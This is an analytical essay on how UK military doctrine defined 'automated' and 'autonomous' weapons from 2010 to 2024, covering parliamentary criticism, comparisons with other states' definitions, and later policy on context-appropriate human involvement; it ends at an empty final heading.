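# How the UK defined autonomous weapons, and why critics said the definition avoided regulation

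## What British military doctrine said, 2010 to 2017

In common international usage, an autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The UK Ministry of Defence (MoD) used "autonomous" only for a machine able to understand "higher level intent and direction", and the government promised not to develop autonomous weapons. Critics replied that the government gave up nothing by making this promise, because no real weapon came close to meeting the definition. UNA-UK, a British association that supports the United Nations, called the framing "sci-fi-esque".

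The wording comes from military doctrine, the written guidance that gives armed forces a common way of thinking about operations. In Britain, the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre, a part of the Ministry of Defence (MoD) at Shrivenham, writes it for all three services. Its formally endorsed texts are Joint Doctrine Publications (JDPs). For urgent needs it issues Joint Doctrine Notes (JDNs), which, *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2010) explains, do not go through the same rigorous approval. The MoD published a second *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2017), this time as a full JDP, to guide service personnel and civilians who buy, operate or support drones. It also meant the text to inform politicians, journalists and the public about British military thinking. Doctrine is not law, and manufacturers and allies remained free to define terms differently.

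A separate weapon review determines whether a new weapon is lawful. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges every state party to decide whether using a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Legal Review of New Weapons*, this duty applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts the weapon. The UK ratified the protocol in 1998. Its reviewers are serving military lawyers at the same centre that writes the doctrine, according to the Ministry of Defence's *UK weapon reviews* (2016). They examine design specifications, intended use and test results, so a weapon that doctrine classes as "automated" must still pass review.

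The British definition predates the international talks on whether autonomous weapons need new rules of their own. States hold these talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts or bans particular kinds of weapon and whose members decide by consensus. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* begins its chronology in 2013, when the member states agreed a mandate for informal meetings of experts, which took place in 2014, 2015 and 2016. The states then set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which first met in November 2017.

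### The two definitions

The definitions of "automated" and "autonomous" both date from JDN 3/10, a quickly issued note of May 2010. The MoD reprinted them word for word in March 2011 in JDN 2/11, *The UK Approach to Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, which was much more widely read. *The Economist* drew on it heavily, and the Commons Defence Committee used it in debating drones. By 2017 the definitions were part of endorsed doctrine, in JDP 0-30.2, with only two hyphens changed ("higher level" gained one and "pre-defined" lost one).

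Under this scheme, an automated system takes inputs from one or more sensors and follows a fixed set of rules, so anyone who knows the rules can predict its output. According to *Armed Forces* (2013) in Hansard, the official record of Parliament, Lord Astor of Hever, a defence minister, told the House of Lords in March 2013 that an automatic weapon was like a car's automatic gearbox, which changes gear in the same way each time the car reaches a certain speed.

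The definition of an autonomous system is longer. It begins by requiring the system to be "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction". Soldiers use "intent" to mean what a commander wants to achieve, as distinct from the steps for achieving it. To meet this requirement, a machine would have to do what a lieutenant does when ordered to keep a road open until nightfall, which is to work out what threatens the road and perhaps do something the orders never mentioned.

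From this understanding, and from its perception of its surroundings, the system must then be able to "take appropriate action to bring about a desired state". This is demanding only because the action has to follow from an understanding of intent. Without that condition, a thermostat would qualify, since it senses the temperature of a room and acts to bring it to a desired level. Similarly, without that condition, a chess program would meet the requirement to choose a course of action from several alternatives, since it does so at every move.

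Only one clause of the definition overlaps with the international usage. Under that clause, the system makes its choice "without depending on human oversight and control", although the MoD added that a human might still be overseeing it. A machine could therefore count as autonomous even if an operator at a screen had the power to intervene, as long as the machine did not need the operator.

According to the last sentence, the overall activity of an autonomous aircraft will be predictable, but its individual actions may not be. An automated system's output, by contrast, follows from its rules. This difference is why the distinction matters legally. In the 2010 note, the Ministry of Defence observed that it had procedures for clearing automated systems for military use, but might struggle to clear autonomous ones under existing law because nobody could reliably foresee what they would do.

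The scheme's weakness is that it treats following rules and being predictable as the same thing. A machine can follow its rules and still surprise the people who wrote them. The MoD partly acknowledged this. It warned in both JDN 2/11 and JDP 0-30.2 that predictability tends to fall as missions and surroundings grow more complex, and that a person would therefore have to keep some supervision over long missions.

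### How high the bar was

Paragraph 206 of JDN 2/11 explains how much "understanding" the definition requires. Autonomous systems, the Ministry of Defence wrote, "will, in effect, be self-aware". Their responses would match or surpass those of a manned aircraft, and they would need the same situational understanding as a human. Technology could not yet deliver this, so no unmanned aircraft in service or in development counted as autonomous.

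In the same paragraph, the MoD also expected that many future systems would run on very complex control rules and that people would call them autonomous. Such a system would still count as automated if someone could show that it followed a set of rules or instructions and lacked a human level of situational understanding. Any computer program follows instructions, so the first condition excludes very little and the second decides nearly every case. Software therefore counts as automated, however complex it is and however much it does unaided, until it understands a situation as well as a person does.

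In its 2010 note, the MoD required an automated system's rules to be "pre-written". It dropped that word in the 2011 note. This small edit also leaves room to class a machine as automated even if it works out some of its rules for itself. The MoD didn't explain the change in the note, and it may have been only tidying.

A passage on increasing automation three chapters later shows the practical effect. The MoD imagined an unmanned aircraft that patrols an area looking for a particular type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor, who decides whether to attack. The MoD wrote that it would be "only a small technical step" to let the aircraft fire based on its own sensors, without consulting a human. This would be "entirely legal" if the controlling system could properly assess the principles of the law of armed conflict, such as distinguishing soldiers from civilians, and satisfied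 the rules of engagement. In common international usage that aircraft is clearly an AWS, but the MoD discussed it as an example of automation. It added that judging proportionality and distinction would probably require some form of artificial intelligence, and that until such a capability arrived, humans would have to stay involved at key stages of most armed missions.

JDP 0-30.2 keeps the earlier references to the patrolling aircraft and the supervisor, but omits the reference to the small technical step and the remark about self-awareness that accompanied the definitions. Readers new to the subject in 2017 therefore saw a demanding definition without the passage that had explained how demanding it was.

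### The ministry's reasons

The MoD had good reasons for wanting a strict vocabulary. Companies and academics used "automatic" and "autonomous" interchangeably, sometimes of the same aircraft, and manufacturers had an incentive to pick the more impressive word. In the Lords exchange of March 2013, Lord Harris of Haringey quoted BAE Systems' website, which described Mantis, a drone demonstrator that the MoD had part-funded, as "able to think for itself". If "autonomous" is used that loosely, it is useless to a lawyer or a commander. In both early notes the ministry said it had kept its definitions as simple as it could while making the essential difference clear, and in JDN 2/11 it conceded that no definition would satisfy everyone.

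JDN 3/10 also expresses concern about public perception. It records that the word "unmanned" had caused confusion about how far humans were in control, and cites a newspaper report that Lord Bingham, a former senior law lord, had likened drones to cluster munitions and landmines. As part of its response, it recommends saying "remotely piloted" to outsiders, because the aircraft has a pilot who sits elsewhere. This was a fair description of the drones Britain was flying, since a crew flew the Reaper, the RAF's armed drone, and a human authorised its strikes. By 2017 the Ministry of Defence had taken a sharper tone, complaining of "misleading debate" about the two terms and hoping to "debunk" mythology about drones.

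These documents openly aimed to manage public perception, which gives sceptics some grounds for suspicion. But officials settled the wording in May 2010, three years before the CCW agreed its mandate to discuss autonomous weapons, so they cannot have drafted it to escape those talks. They also did not think the category of autonomous systems would stay empty for ever. In JDN 2/11, the MoD reported a rough consensus that artificial intelligence, as opposed to clever automation, was five to fifteen years away.

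JDN 2/11 does not consistently follow the MoD's own distinction between automated and autonomous systems. Its legal discussion describes C-RAM, a gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds, as "fully automated", but its discussion of ethics eight pages later lists C-RAM among "autonomous weapon systems". Elsewhere the note treats autonomy as a matter of degree: it increases, it is currently limited, and some of it is "probably achievable now" where targets are easy to tell apart. Most people use the word this way, but this usage does not fit a definition that only a machine with human-level understanding can meet.

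### The promise, and the Phalanx gun

The wording of the government's pledge changed over these years. JDN 2/11 said the MoD had no intention of developing systems that operate "without human intervention in the weapon command and control chain". That version depends on whether a human takes part, not on how intelligent the machine is, so it would cover the aircraft that fires on the basis of its own sensors. Lord Astor gave much the same undertaking in March 2013, and added that the operation of weapons would "always—always—be under human control".

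Three months later the Foreign Office minister Alistair Burt went further. In a Commons debate in June (Hansard, 2013), the Labour MP Nia Griffith defined lethal autonomous robots as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This is a functional definition, based on what the weapon does without a human. On that occasion, at least, Burt accepted this international meaning of the term as correct before telling the House that the UK had no fully autonomous weapons and "no intention of developing them".

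Another Labour MP, Paul Flynn, said the Navy already had a weapon that worked without human intervention once someone had set its parameters, and asked what the difference was. Burt replied that setting the parameters was the human element. He called a ship's missile defence, which fires without an operator pressing a button each time, an automatic system, and said lethal autonomous robots would be "a step beyond". His reply is hard to reconcile with the definition he had just accepted, because a missile defence system, once switched on, selects and engages targets without further intervention. Someone also sets the parameters of every machine, so doing so doesn't distinguish automatic systems from autonomous ones.

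Burt also declined to turn the policy into a formal moratorium, arguing that existing law was robust enough. He reserved the right to develop and use technology, within the law, as it evolved.

JDP 0-30.2 brought these positions together as doctrine. In paragraph 2.1, the MoD said its definitions of the two terms were important because UK policy on autonomous weapons and the British interpretation of international law depended on them. It repeated the ministers' line in paragraph 2.6 that fully autonomous weapons did not exist and were "not likely to be for many years, if at all". It said the armed forces needed "increasing automation, not autonomy" (paragraph 4.16), and argued that commanders and politicians were unlikely to want a machine that limited their own decisions (paragraph 4.17). In paragraph 4.18, it said the UK had no armed autonomous aircraft and no intention of developing them,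 and pledged that UK weapons would always be under human control.

The Phalanx gun illustrates what that assurance covered. Phalanx entered service in the 1980s and, like C-RAM, which was developed from it, has automatic modes for destroying incoming rockets. The MoD classed it as automated. It argued that such a weapon is easier to defend in law because the threat arrives too fast for a human to respond, and stressed that the gun is used only in self-defence, against incoming fire, with rounds that destroy themselves. These are serious points in the gun's favour, but they concern its targets and setting, not its intelligence. Under the 2017 text, human control of a weapon in automatic mode lies with the person who sets its parameters beforehand, so a weapon can pick out and fire at each target by itself and still count as under human control.

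### From aircraft to weapons in general

The definitions originated in a glossary for unmanned aircraft. The definition of "automated" is limited at the start to "the unmanned aircraft context", and the definition of "autonomous" ends with a sentence about aircraft. Under the same glossary, anything built mainly to deliver a warhead and not to return is not an unmanned aircraft, which excludes cruise and ballistic missiles.

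By 2017 the MoD was applying its aircraft definitions of "automated" and "autonomous" to weapons generally. JDP 0-30.2 refers readers to those definitions and uses them to classify a gun. Paragraph 4.17 repeats the earlier wording, describing "fully autonomous weapons systems" as machines that understand higher-level intent and can decide on a course of action without depending on a human. A large drone does a pilot's job, so comparing it with a human pilot was at least natural, but it is much less clear why a missile or a gun should have to match a pilot's understanding to count as autonomous.

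The same paragraph mentions that the MoD and the Foreign Office were discussing autonomous weapons with other states under the CCW. According to the page for *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (JDP 0-30.2)* (2017), the MoD put the publication online on 12 September 2017, two months before the GGE first met.

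## The 2018 Lords report and the charge that the definition avoided regulation

Seven months after the MoD published its 2017 doctrine, the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence called the definition "clearly out of step with the definitions used by most other governments" in its report *AI in the UK* (2018). The committee said that the wording limited Britain's part in international debates on autonomous weapons and its claim to moral leadership there, and that it "hamstrings attempts to arrive at an internationally agreed definition" (para. 345). It asked the government to convene a panel of military and AI experts to bring the British wording into line with the rest of the world within eight months (para. 346).

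Autonomous weapons took up only thirteen paragraphs of the report, and the committee admitted that it had not studied them as a full inquiry would. Its witnesses disagreed about what counted as an autonomous weapon. Alvin Wilby, a vice-president of the defence company Thales, thought the Israeli Harpy drone qualified because it can circle over an area and select which target to attack. Noel Sharkey, a professor of robotics at Sheffield, disagreed because he considered Harpy a fairly simple computer system. Major Kitty McKendrick, a visiting fellow at the think tank Chatham House, would not call a weapon "genuinely autonomous" if it identified targets by looking for certain features, since it was following a predictable program. Her view is very close to the ministry's own distinction, and Sharkey's view of Harpy is somewhat similar.

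Sharkey was nonetheless the British definition's sharpest critic. He told the committee that it set the bar so high as to be practically meaningless, because a weapon would have to be "aware and show intention". The MoD's definition actually required the machine to understand its commander's intent, not to have intentions of its own. But the MoD had also written in 2011 that such machines would in effect be self-aware, so Sharkey was right about how high the definition set the bar.

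### What other states wrote

Sharkey gave the committee eight other states' definitions, and it concluded that none seemed to set as high a threshold as Britain's. *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Taddeo and Blanchard, 2022) later compared twelve official definitions and also found the British threshold "atypically high". The definitions themselves are more mixed than the committee's conclusion suggests.

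The American definition is functional. Directive 3000.09, which the US Department of Defense issued in 2012 and kept in substance in 2023, defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". The weapon still counts if an operator is watching and can override it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) adopted a similar test in 2016. It wanted to include some existing weapons so that people could work out what makes those acceptable before judging new ones.

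In 2017, Norway described autonomous weapons as those that search for, identify and attack targets without an operator intervening. It excluded highly automatic weapons already in use that operate within tight limits of space and time, but the committee's list left out this qualification.

Other governments defined the category much more narrowly. In 2016, France required a total absence of human supervision, with no communication link to the chain of command, and said that such weapons did not yet exist. China's 2018 description included the criteria that the weapons could not be stopped once started and would kill regardless of circumstances. Canada, which was not on the committee's list, had no official definition, but in 2018 its defence department used one based on a system's "understanding of the world, itself, and the situation", which is about as demanding as the British text.

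The British definition was unusual in how much understanding it required of a machine, but the French definition also described a category with no existing weapons in it. The two categories were empty for different reasons. An engineer could partly meet the French definition by removing a weapon's radio, while meeting the British one would require building a machine that understands orders as an officer does.

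### One drone under different tests

Operators could give an armed drone an area to patrol and a stored list of radar signals used by enemy air defences. If the drone detected a matching signal inside that area, it would fire a missile at the source without a further command. It would return to base after each mission.

Under UK doctrine this drone is automated, because it compares sensor input with a list and acts on a fixed rule. An engineer who knows the list can predict how the drone will respond to any given signal. Nobody can predict before take-off which radar it will hit or what will be next to that radar, but the MoD's test concerns the drone's rules, not the circumstances in which it applies them. The drone also falls far short of understanding higher-level intent, since it has no information about why its commander wants the radars destroyed and cannot detect when that reason no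 longer applies.

Under the US directive the same drone is autonomous, because it selects and engages targets after activation with no further human input. The operators' list doesn't change this, because it specifies only a type of target, and the drone picks the individual radar and the moment to attack. The scholar Heather Roff, whom Taddeo and Blanchard cite, complained that the directive leaves it unclear whether "select" includes detecting a target. That ambiguity doesn't affect this case, because the drone both detects and selects its targets.

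The table applies the other definitions to the same drone, using the wording that Taddeo and Blanchard collected.

| Definition | What it requires | Does it cover the drone? |
|---|---|---|
| UK, 2017 | Understanding of higher-level intent | No |
| US, 2012 | Selects and engages targets without further human intervention | Yes |
| ICRC, 2016 | Selects and attacks targets without human intervention | Yes |
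| Norway, 2017 | Searches for, identifies and attacks targets with no operator intervening, beyond tight limits of space and time | Yes, unless the patrol is very small and brief |
| Netherlands, 2017 | Attacks targets that match preset criteria, when no human can stop the attack once launched | Only if nobody can call it off |
| France, 2016 | No human supervision and no link to the chain of command | No, if it keeps a radio link |
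| Canada, 2018 | Chooses among courses of action from an understanding of the world, itself and the situation | Probably not |
| China, 2018 | Among other things, impossible to stop, indiscriminate, and able to learn beyond human expectations | No |

The American label does not amount to a ban. The US government's working paper for the UN talks, *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), explains that the directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and describes this as a deliberate decision to permit weapons in which software directs the targeting. The United States could therefore build the drone, but only as a country that openly allows some autonomous weapons, whereas Britain could build it and still say that it had none.

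### Whether the pledge ruled anything out

Critics of the British wording made three complaints that are easily confused but need separate evidence. They said that it made the government's pledge meaningless, that it obstructed a treaty, and that the ministry had chosen it for that purpose.

Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty provision on weapon reviews, made the complaint about the pledge most clearly. Its response to the report, *Lords AI committee*, warned that Britain might adopt weapons that choose and attack targets without acceptable human control but fall outside the British definition. The radar-hunting drone could be such a weapon. Three months later, the group's *Shifting definitions* (2018) argued that the pledge "could appear progressive without actually applying any constraint" on the development of more autonomous weapons.

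The critics were right about the pledge itself, since by the MoD's own account nothing yet fell under it. Taddeo and Blanchard concede that defining a technology early may let regulators act before it arrives. The pledge will start to matter if machines one day understand intent as an officer does, but by then drones that hunt radars or vehicles by themselves could have been in service for years.

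One of the government's two better answers was its separate promise that British weapons would always be under human control, which doesn't depend on the meaning of "autonomous". Alistair Burt had exposed the weakness of this promise in 2013, when he counted setting a weapon's parameters as the human element. The drone's operators set its area and its list of signals, so by that standard they control it. In its 2017 doctrine, the MoD described a patrolling drone whose attack a human authorises, but it did not say that human control always required such authorisation.

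The other answer was the weapon review, which limits the critics' case because the drone would need one under any label. The Ministry of Defence counted data links and target-processing software among the things its lawyers might examine, and they reviewed equipment bought from abroad even if the seller's government had already done so. But the reviewers decide only whether forces can use a weapon lawfully. Whether Britain should let a machine make a lawful decision is a policy question, which the pledge seemed to settle but didn't.

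Roger Bickerstaff, a technology lawyer, wrote in SCL's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018) that the demanding definition let the MoD avoid the question of whether it should be developing and deploying AI weapons. That is a fair account of the policy debate.

### Whether the wording obstructed a treaty

The government quickly rejected the committee's recommendation. In UK Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons* (2018), a defence minister answered an MP's question fifteen days after the report came out, saying that the ministry had "no plans to change the definition of an autonomous system". The minister explained that the GGE was still considering the matter and had not yet agreed on a definition. The formal reply, the UK government's *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee's Report* (2018), followed in June and repeated the answer almost word for word. Officials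 did not mention the proposed panel of experts.

The government's reply is weak. The committee had complained that the British definition made agreement at the UN harder, and the government gave the lack of agreement as its reason for keeping the definition. The UN body decides by consensus, so every member could give the same reason and wait for the others.

But the committee's own claim is hard to prove. According to Taddeo and Blanchard, some participants in the 2017 UN meeting thought it premature or unhelpful even to start defining the weapons. It was also hard to infer a state's position on a treaty from how broadly it defined them. China supported a ban but defined the weapons so narrowly that the ban would cover very little. The United States defined them broadly and opposed any new measures. According to SCL, Australia, Israel, Russia and South Korea also opposed new measures. By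 the autumn of 2018, twenty-six countries wanted an outright ban, but under the consensus rule they could not get one over those objections.

Britain also openly opposed a ban. Matt Hancock, the minister who gave evidence to the committee, said that existing humanitarian law was enough to regulate future weapons. A government with that view could have adopted the American definition in full and still refused a treaty. There is little sign that the British wording held up the talks in Geneva, though it probably made British diplomats less useful there, because they were describing a different kind of machine from the one many other delegations had in mind.

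The ministry also had a reasonable argument against settling legal definitions early. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Human-machine teaming* (2018), a Joint Concept Note (JCN 1/18) on the future use of robotics and AI, describes Nevada's first law on driverless cars. The law defined an autonomous vehicle as one that substituted artificial intelligence for human decisions. Legislators found that this heavily restricted sales of ordinary cars with anti-lock brakes and crash avoidance, and they soon repealed the law. A careless functional definition of weapons could go wrong in a similar way. One way to avoid this is to make an exception for existing automatic weapons, as Norway had done in its own description.

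### Whether the ministry chose it for that purpose

The UK Ministry of Defence has a good argument on timing, because its definition predates the UN talks. In its 2010 note, the ministry gave ordinary reasons for writing a glossary: the rapid and "at times almost chaotic" development of drones had produced a confusion of terms, and NATO had not yet adopted a standard vocabulary.

They do not explain why officials later used the glossary in the UN talks. In a 2016 contribution to the CCW, which Taddeo and Blanchard reprint, the Foreign Office made the test stricter by requiring a fully autonomous weapon to understand precisely what its commander intended to do "and perhaps more importantly why". By 2017 at the latest, when the MoD tied the definitions to policy and law in its doctrine, officials knew that their work on the definitions went beyond clarifying vocabulary.

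That link to policy can support suspicion, but it also has a more mundane reading. If the government had adopted the American definition and kept its pledge unchanged, Britain would already have owned an autonomous weapon, because the Phalanx gun meets that definition in automatic mode. Changing the definition would therefore have meant rewriting the pledge and saying which autonomous weapons Britain wanted to keep. The MoD knew Phalanx was an awkward case. Its stated position in September 2017 was that it operated no lethal autonomous weapons, "while accepting that systems such as Phalanx CIWS are very highly automated".

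Officials may well have preferred to avoid that argument, which would have given them a motive for keeping the definition. But avoiding an awkward policy statement is a less serious charge than trying to defeat regulation, and none of these critics produced a document showing that officials intended to do that. Even Bickerstaff, the bluntest of them, described what the definition allowed the ministry to do and did not allege a plan.

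### The ministry loosens the term, and Article 36 changes its advice

The UK Ministry of Defence published JCN 1/18 in May 2018, a month after the Lords report. In Annex A, it conceded that there was no clear and universally agreed boundary between automation and autonomy, because people used the terms differently in different settings. Engineers and soldiers often call a machine autonomous if it can do its job without continuous human control, and in that sense even a landmine may qualify. In ethical and legal debate, the word often implies agency and independent decision-making, which the MoD thought were arguably reserved for sentient beings. The MoD suggested that autonomy was often more useful as a relative term, describing how far a machine can accomplish a particular task, than as a yes-or-no label.

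On that approach, someone assessing the radar-hunting drone would consider each function separately. The drone navigates, detects and selects targets, and fires on its own, while people choose the area and the list. This description is far more informative than "automated". But Taddeo and Blanchard reject the MoD's claim that the boundary is subjective. They argue that in computer science, an agent is autonomous if it can change its own internal state without another agent's direct intervention, and that a machine that only follows rules can meet that test.

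The MoD kept its old definition, reprinting it in the note's lexicon with small changes that extended it beyond aircraft. "Unmanned aircraft" became "unmanned vehicle or platform" in one entry and "unmanned system" in the other. In the same note, the ministry left open the option of using highly automated weapons, suggesting that some might one day comply with the law of armed conflict better than existing weapons, and that a state might then struggle to justify not using them.

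Article 36 saw the annex as a "subtle but significant" response to pressure from parliamentarians. The group had welcomed the committee's report in April, but in July it thought it "probably prudent for the UK not to rush to a revised definition". States at the UN were beginning to agree that discussion should centre on the human role, and Article 36 wanted Britain to specify what control people must keep over identifying targets and deciding to apply force to them at particular places and times. It also urged the government to support formal negotiations.

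This advice suggests that the government's refusal to write a new definition within eight months was no great failure, since a leading critic thought one could wait. But it also strengthens the case against the government, because the alternative Article 36 proposed would have required ministers to say whether setting a weapon's parameters in advance was enough control, and they had not done so.

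### The Lords return to the subject

The House of Lords debated the report on 19 November 2018. Lord Clement-Jones, who had chaired the committee, complained that the MoD relied on a distinction between automated and autonomous weapons "which no other country shares" (House of Lords, *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report)*, 2018). He found this "deeply worrying", especially as Britain appeared to be developing autonomous drones.

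Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former defence secretary, told the House of Lords that the UK's definition prevented the UN process from agreeing on one. He also said that the definition depended on there being no difference between "automatic" and "autonomous", which is the opposite of the ministry's position. But he attributed only a modest part of the deadlock to Britain. He said the major military powers had shown little constructive engagement, and that the United States, and consequently Russia and China, were unlikely to lead. He predicted that the expert discussion would "never end", and he wanted legislators and the public to help settle British policy, which he thought too important to leave to a panel of soldiers and specialists.

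Lord Henley, a business minister, replied in the House of Lords that the government continued to engage "across government and internationally" on autonomous weapons and that he would not want to go much further than that. He did not mention the definition. A peer later asked what representations the government had received about the definition since the committee reported. In written answer HL15333 (UK Parliament, *Question to the Ministry of Defence*), the government acknowledged "some representations" from parliamentarians, quoted the committee's recommendation, and said again that the UN group had not reached consensus.

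## From a disputed definition to none, 2019 to 2024

The government stopped using the higher-level intent definition at some point between May 2018, when the MoD reprinted it in JCN 1/18, and February 2021, when the government told the Lords that it now used NATO's terms. The Lords had raised the matter again in December 2020, in a follow-up to the 2018 committee's report. The government was planning an Autonomy Development Centre to speed up work on military AI, and the Lords warned that the centre's work would suffer as long as Britain defined autonomous weapons differently from its partners. They wanted the centre to make aligning the definitions its first priority.

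In its *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the UK Government agreed that official definitions should not "diverge from our allies" and said that Britain had recently accepted NATO's definitions of "autonomous" and "autonomy". It said the MoD had used several definitions over the years, mainly to distinguish autonomous systems from unmanned or automated ones, and not as the basis of an ethical framework. This is in tension with JDP 0-30.2, in which the MoD had written that its policy on autonomous weapons depended on the definitions. The MoD later replaced that publication with *UK Air Power* (JDP 0-30), a general one on air power.

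The government attached a table comparing definitions. For "automated system" and "autonomous system", the British, American and French entries all refer the reader to NATO. For "autonomous weapon system", the British entry is "No operative definition", while the table gives texts from the United States, France, the ICRC and the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of states that speaks collectively at the UN talks.

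So the government had aligned Britain with its allies on a different term from the one the Lords had asked about. It acknowledged that NATO's definitions covered autonomous systems in general, not weapons specifically. On autonomous weapons, it argued that people used the term inconsistently, some for any weapon with a degree of autonomy and others only for weapons outside meaningful human control. It added that the GGE had not yet agreed on a definition, which left "no common standard against which to align". That was formally true, but the American, Non-Aligned and ICRC texts in the government's own table all describe a weapon that selects and attacks targets without a human, and only the French text is very different.

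### What NATO's wording requires

NATO defines an automated system much as the old British doctrine did, as one that follows predetermined rules to a predictable outcome. It defines an autonomous system as one that makes decisions and acts on them to reach "desired goals" within "defined parameters". The system relies on what it has learned and on a picture of its situation that it keeps updating, and the course of action it follows is "optimal but potentially unpredictable".

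A machine no longer has to understand its commander's intent to count as autonomous, so the threshold is lower, though it is hard to tell by how much. The radar-hunting drone has a goal (destroying radars), parameters (its patrol area and list of signals) and some awareness of its surroundings. It is autonomous if the outcome is which radar it hits, because nobody can predict that. But it is automated if the outcome is its response to a given signal, which is predictable. NATO's wording doesn't settle which reading is right.

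Lord Browne of Ladyton, the former defence secretary who had criticised the old definition in 2018, made a related objection in April 2024, telling the Lords that NATO left "desired", "goals", "unpredictable" and, "extraordinarily, 'parameters'" undefined (Hansard, 2024). The last omission matters most for British policy, because Alistair Burt had told the Commons in 2013 that setting a weapon's parameters was the human element. Both a weapon restricted to one hilltop for ten minutes and one restricted to a province for a month operate within defined parameters.

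### A condition in place of a definition

In June 2022 the MoD published a policy statement, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, together with its Defence AI Strategy. The statement required weapons that identify, select and attack targets to have "context-appropriate human involvement". James Cartlidge, the minister for defence procurement, restated the position in 2023. Forces News reported him as saying that the MoD did not rule out putting AI in weapons but insisted on such involvement.

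The 2022 policy sets a condition that a weapon and the people using it must meet, rather than defining which weapons belong to a category. It does describe a class of weapons by their function, in terms close to the American description. That class includes Phalanx and the radar-hunting drone, which the 2017 doctrine had put outside the category covered by the government's pledge. This was an improvement, but the policy doesn't forbid any weapon just for belonging to that class, so its force depends entirely on how much human involvement a given context requires.

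The fullest explanation came later, in the Ministry of Defence's *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024). Human involvement means that qualified and authorised people use their judgement to "influence, direct or limit" a system's behaviour at many points in its life, from design to the investigation after an attack. The context includes the purpose, the surroundings, the likely threats and the risk of the system misbehaving. A fight at sea or a fast air-defence system might justify more autonomy than a fight in a crowded city.

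It makes sense not to set a single minimum level of human control. A minimum strict enough for street fighting could leave a ship defenceless against a missile, and one loose enough for the ship would be reckless in the street. But the MoD lists "setting system parameters" among the forms of control during use, which restates Burt's 2013 answer more carefully. By that standard, trained operators who choose the drone's area and its list of signals have been involved. The MoD judges case by case whether they have been involved enough, and it has not said which cases would fail.

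Two witnesses to the second Lords inquiry differed over how serious this gap was. In the AI in Weapons Systems Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) for 29 June, Taniel Yusef, a visiting researcher at Cambridge who also worked with the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, asked which contexts the MoD meant, who would decide what was appropriate, how they would measure it and who could check. Christian Enemark, a professor of international relations at Southampton, called the phrase constructive and thought it might win support abroad, but he agreed that the work of spelling out what it meant "has yet to be done".

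### The second committee's proposal

The Lords had set up that inquiry, the AI in Weapon Systems Committee, in January 2023, with Lord Lisvane as chair. Lord Clement-Jones, who had chaired the 2018 committee, had suggested it, and he and Lord Browne were members. The committee published its report on 1 December with a summary, UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality* (2023), in which it remarked that "surprisingly" the UK had no operational definition of autonomous weapons. The MoD had told the committee in written evidence that such terms had "acquired a meaning beyond their literal interpretation", and had argued that a narrow definition could soon go out of date and hold back international talks.

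The committee thought a "future-proofed" definition was possible and proposed two. It defined a "fully" autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can identify, select, and engage targets with lethal force", and do so "without further intervention by an operator". "Partially" autonomous systems were those with "varying degrees of decision-making autonomy in critical functions". The critical functions it listed ranged from identifying and classifying a target to intercepting and engaging it.

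The radar-hunting drone is fully autonomous under the first definition. The second is so broad that it would probably cover a weapon whose software only picks out possible targets for a human to approve. That breadth would be a serious fault in a ban, but the committee wanted the definitions for making policy and taking part in talks.

Phalanx is harder to classify. In automatic mode it identifies, selects and engages targets, but those targets are missiles, and it is unclear whether destroying a missile counts as using lethal force. Lord Hamilton of Epsom, a former defence minister on the committee, told the Lords in 2024 that he would be surprised if the Navy were not using Phalanx "as an AWS" against Houthi missiles in the Red Sea.

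Noel Sharkey, who had attacked the old British wording in 2018, would have left Phalanx out of the definition. In the AI in Weapons Systems Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) for 8 June, he recommended a one-line definition on the American model, covering any weapon that, once activated, can select targets and kill them without further human supervision. He considered delegating the decision to kill the decisive step. He gave the example of MANTIS, a German air-defence gun, which he found acceptable for shooting down mortar shells. According to the manufacturer's small print, however, the system could also locate where a mortar had fired from. If the gun then attacked that spot by itself, without anyone checking for civilians nearby, Sharkey would call it an autonomous weapon. He called munitions that hunt radars a "cusp" case, since the radar might be on a hospital roof.

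The American directive uses "engage" where Sharkey used "kill", and that difference determines whether a ship's missile defence counts as an autonomous weapon. This gives some support to the MoD's caution, because even people who want a short functional definition can disagree about weapons that have been in service for decades.

Richard Moyes, the managing director of Article 36, instead defined the weapons by how they work. A person activates the weapon, and its sensors then determine exactly where and when it applies force. This definition includes missile defences, which he accepted because he did not want to ban everything he had defined. He wanted to prohibit weapons that target people and weapons that their users cannot control, such as those that keep learning new target profiles after launch. He wanted rules on how long the rest could operate and over how large an area. When Lord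 Grocott pressed him to name an existing weapon that nobody could use with meaningful human control, he was not sure that there was one.

Some critics of British policy did not think a definition was urgent. Paddy Walker, a former cavalry officer and a researcher at the University of Buckingham, said on the same day that people should not get "too hung up" on precise definitions. He was concerned with whether a commander could still understand the effects a weapon would produce. Yusef said that treaty negotiations almost never begin with definitions, and that requiring states to agree on one first would keep them from making progress.

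In his written evidence to the committee, *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, Enemark urged the government to move its definition of an autonomous system closer to the American and ICRC ones. He still quoted the "higher-level intent" wording as Britain's, two years after the government had told the Lords that it used NATO's definition, which suggests that the change had attracted little notice. He also argued that a weapon can fall short of "fully autonomous" and still leave its operators with less control than is morally acceptable, which is a reason not to expect too much of any definition.

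Enemark did see signs that the British position was changing. In May 2023 Britain had joined allies in proposing draft articles at the UN talks. The introductory statement described autonomous weapons in much the same language as the Americans and the ICRC used. It was heavily hedged, and Enemark admitted that he might be reading it optimistically, but Britain had still endorsed a functional description a few months before the MoD refused to adopt one.

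### Why the government refused

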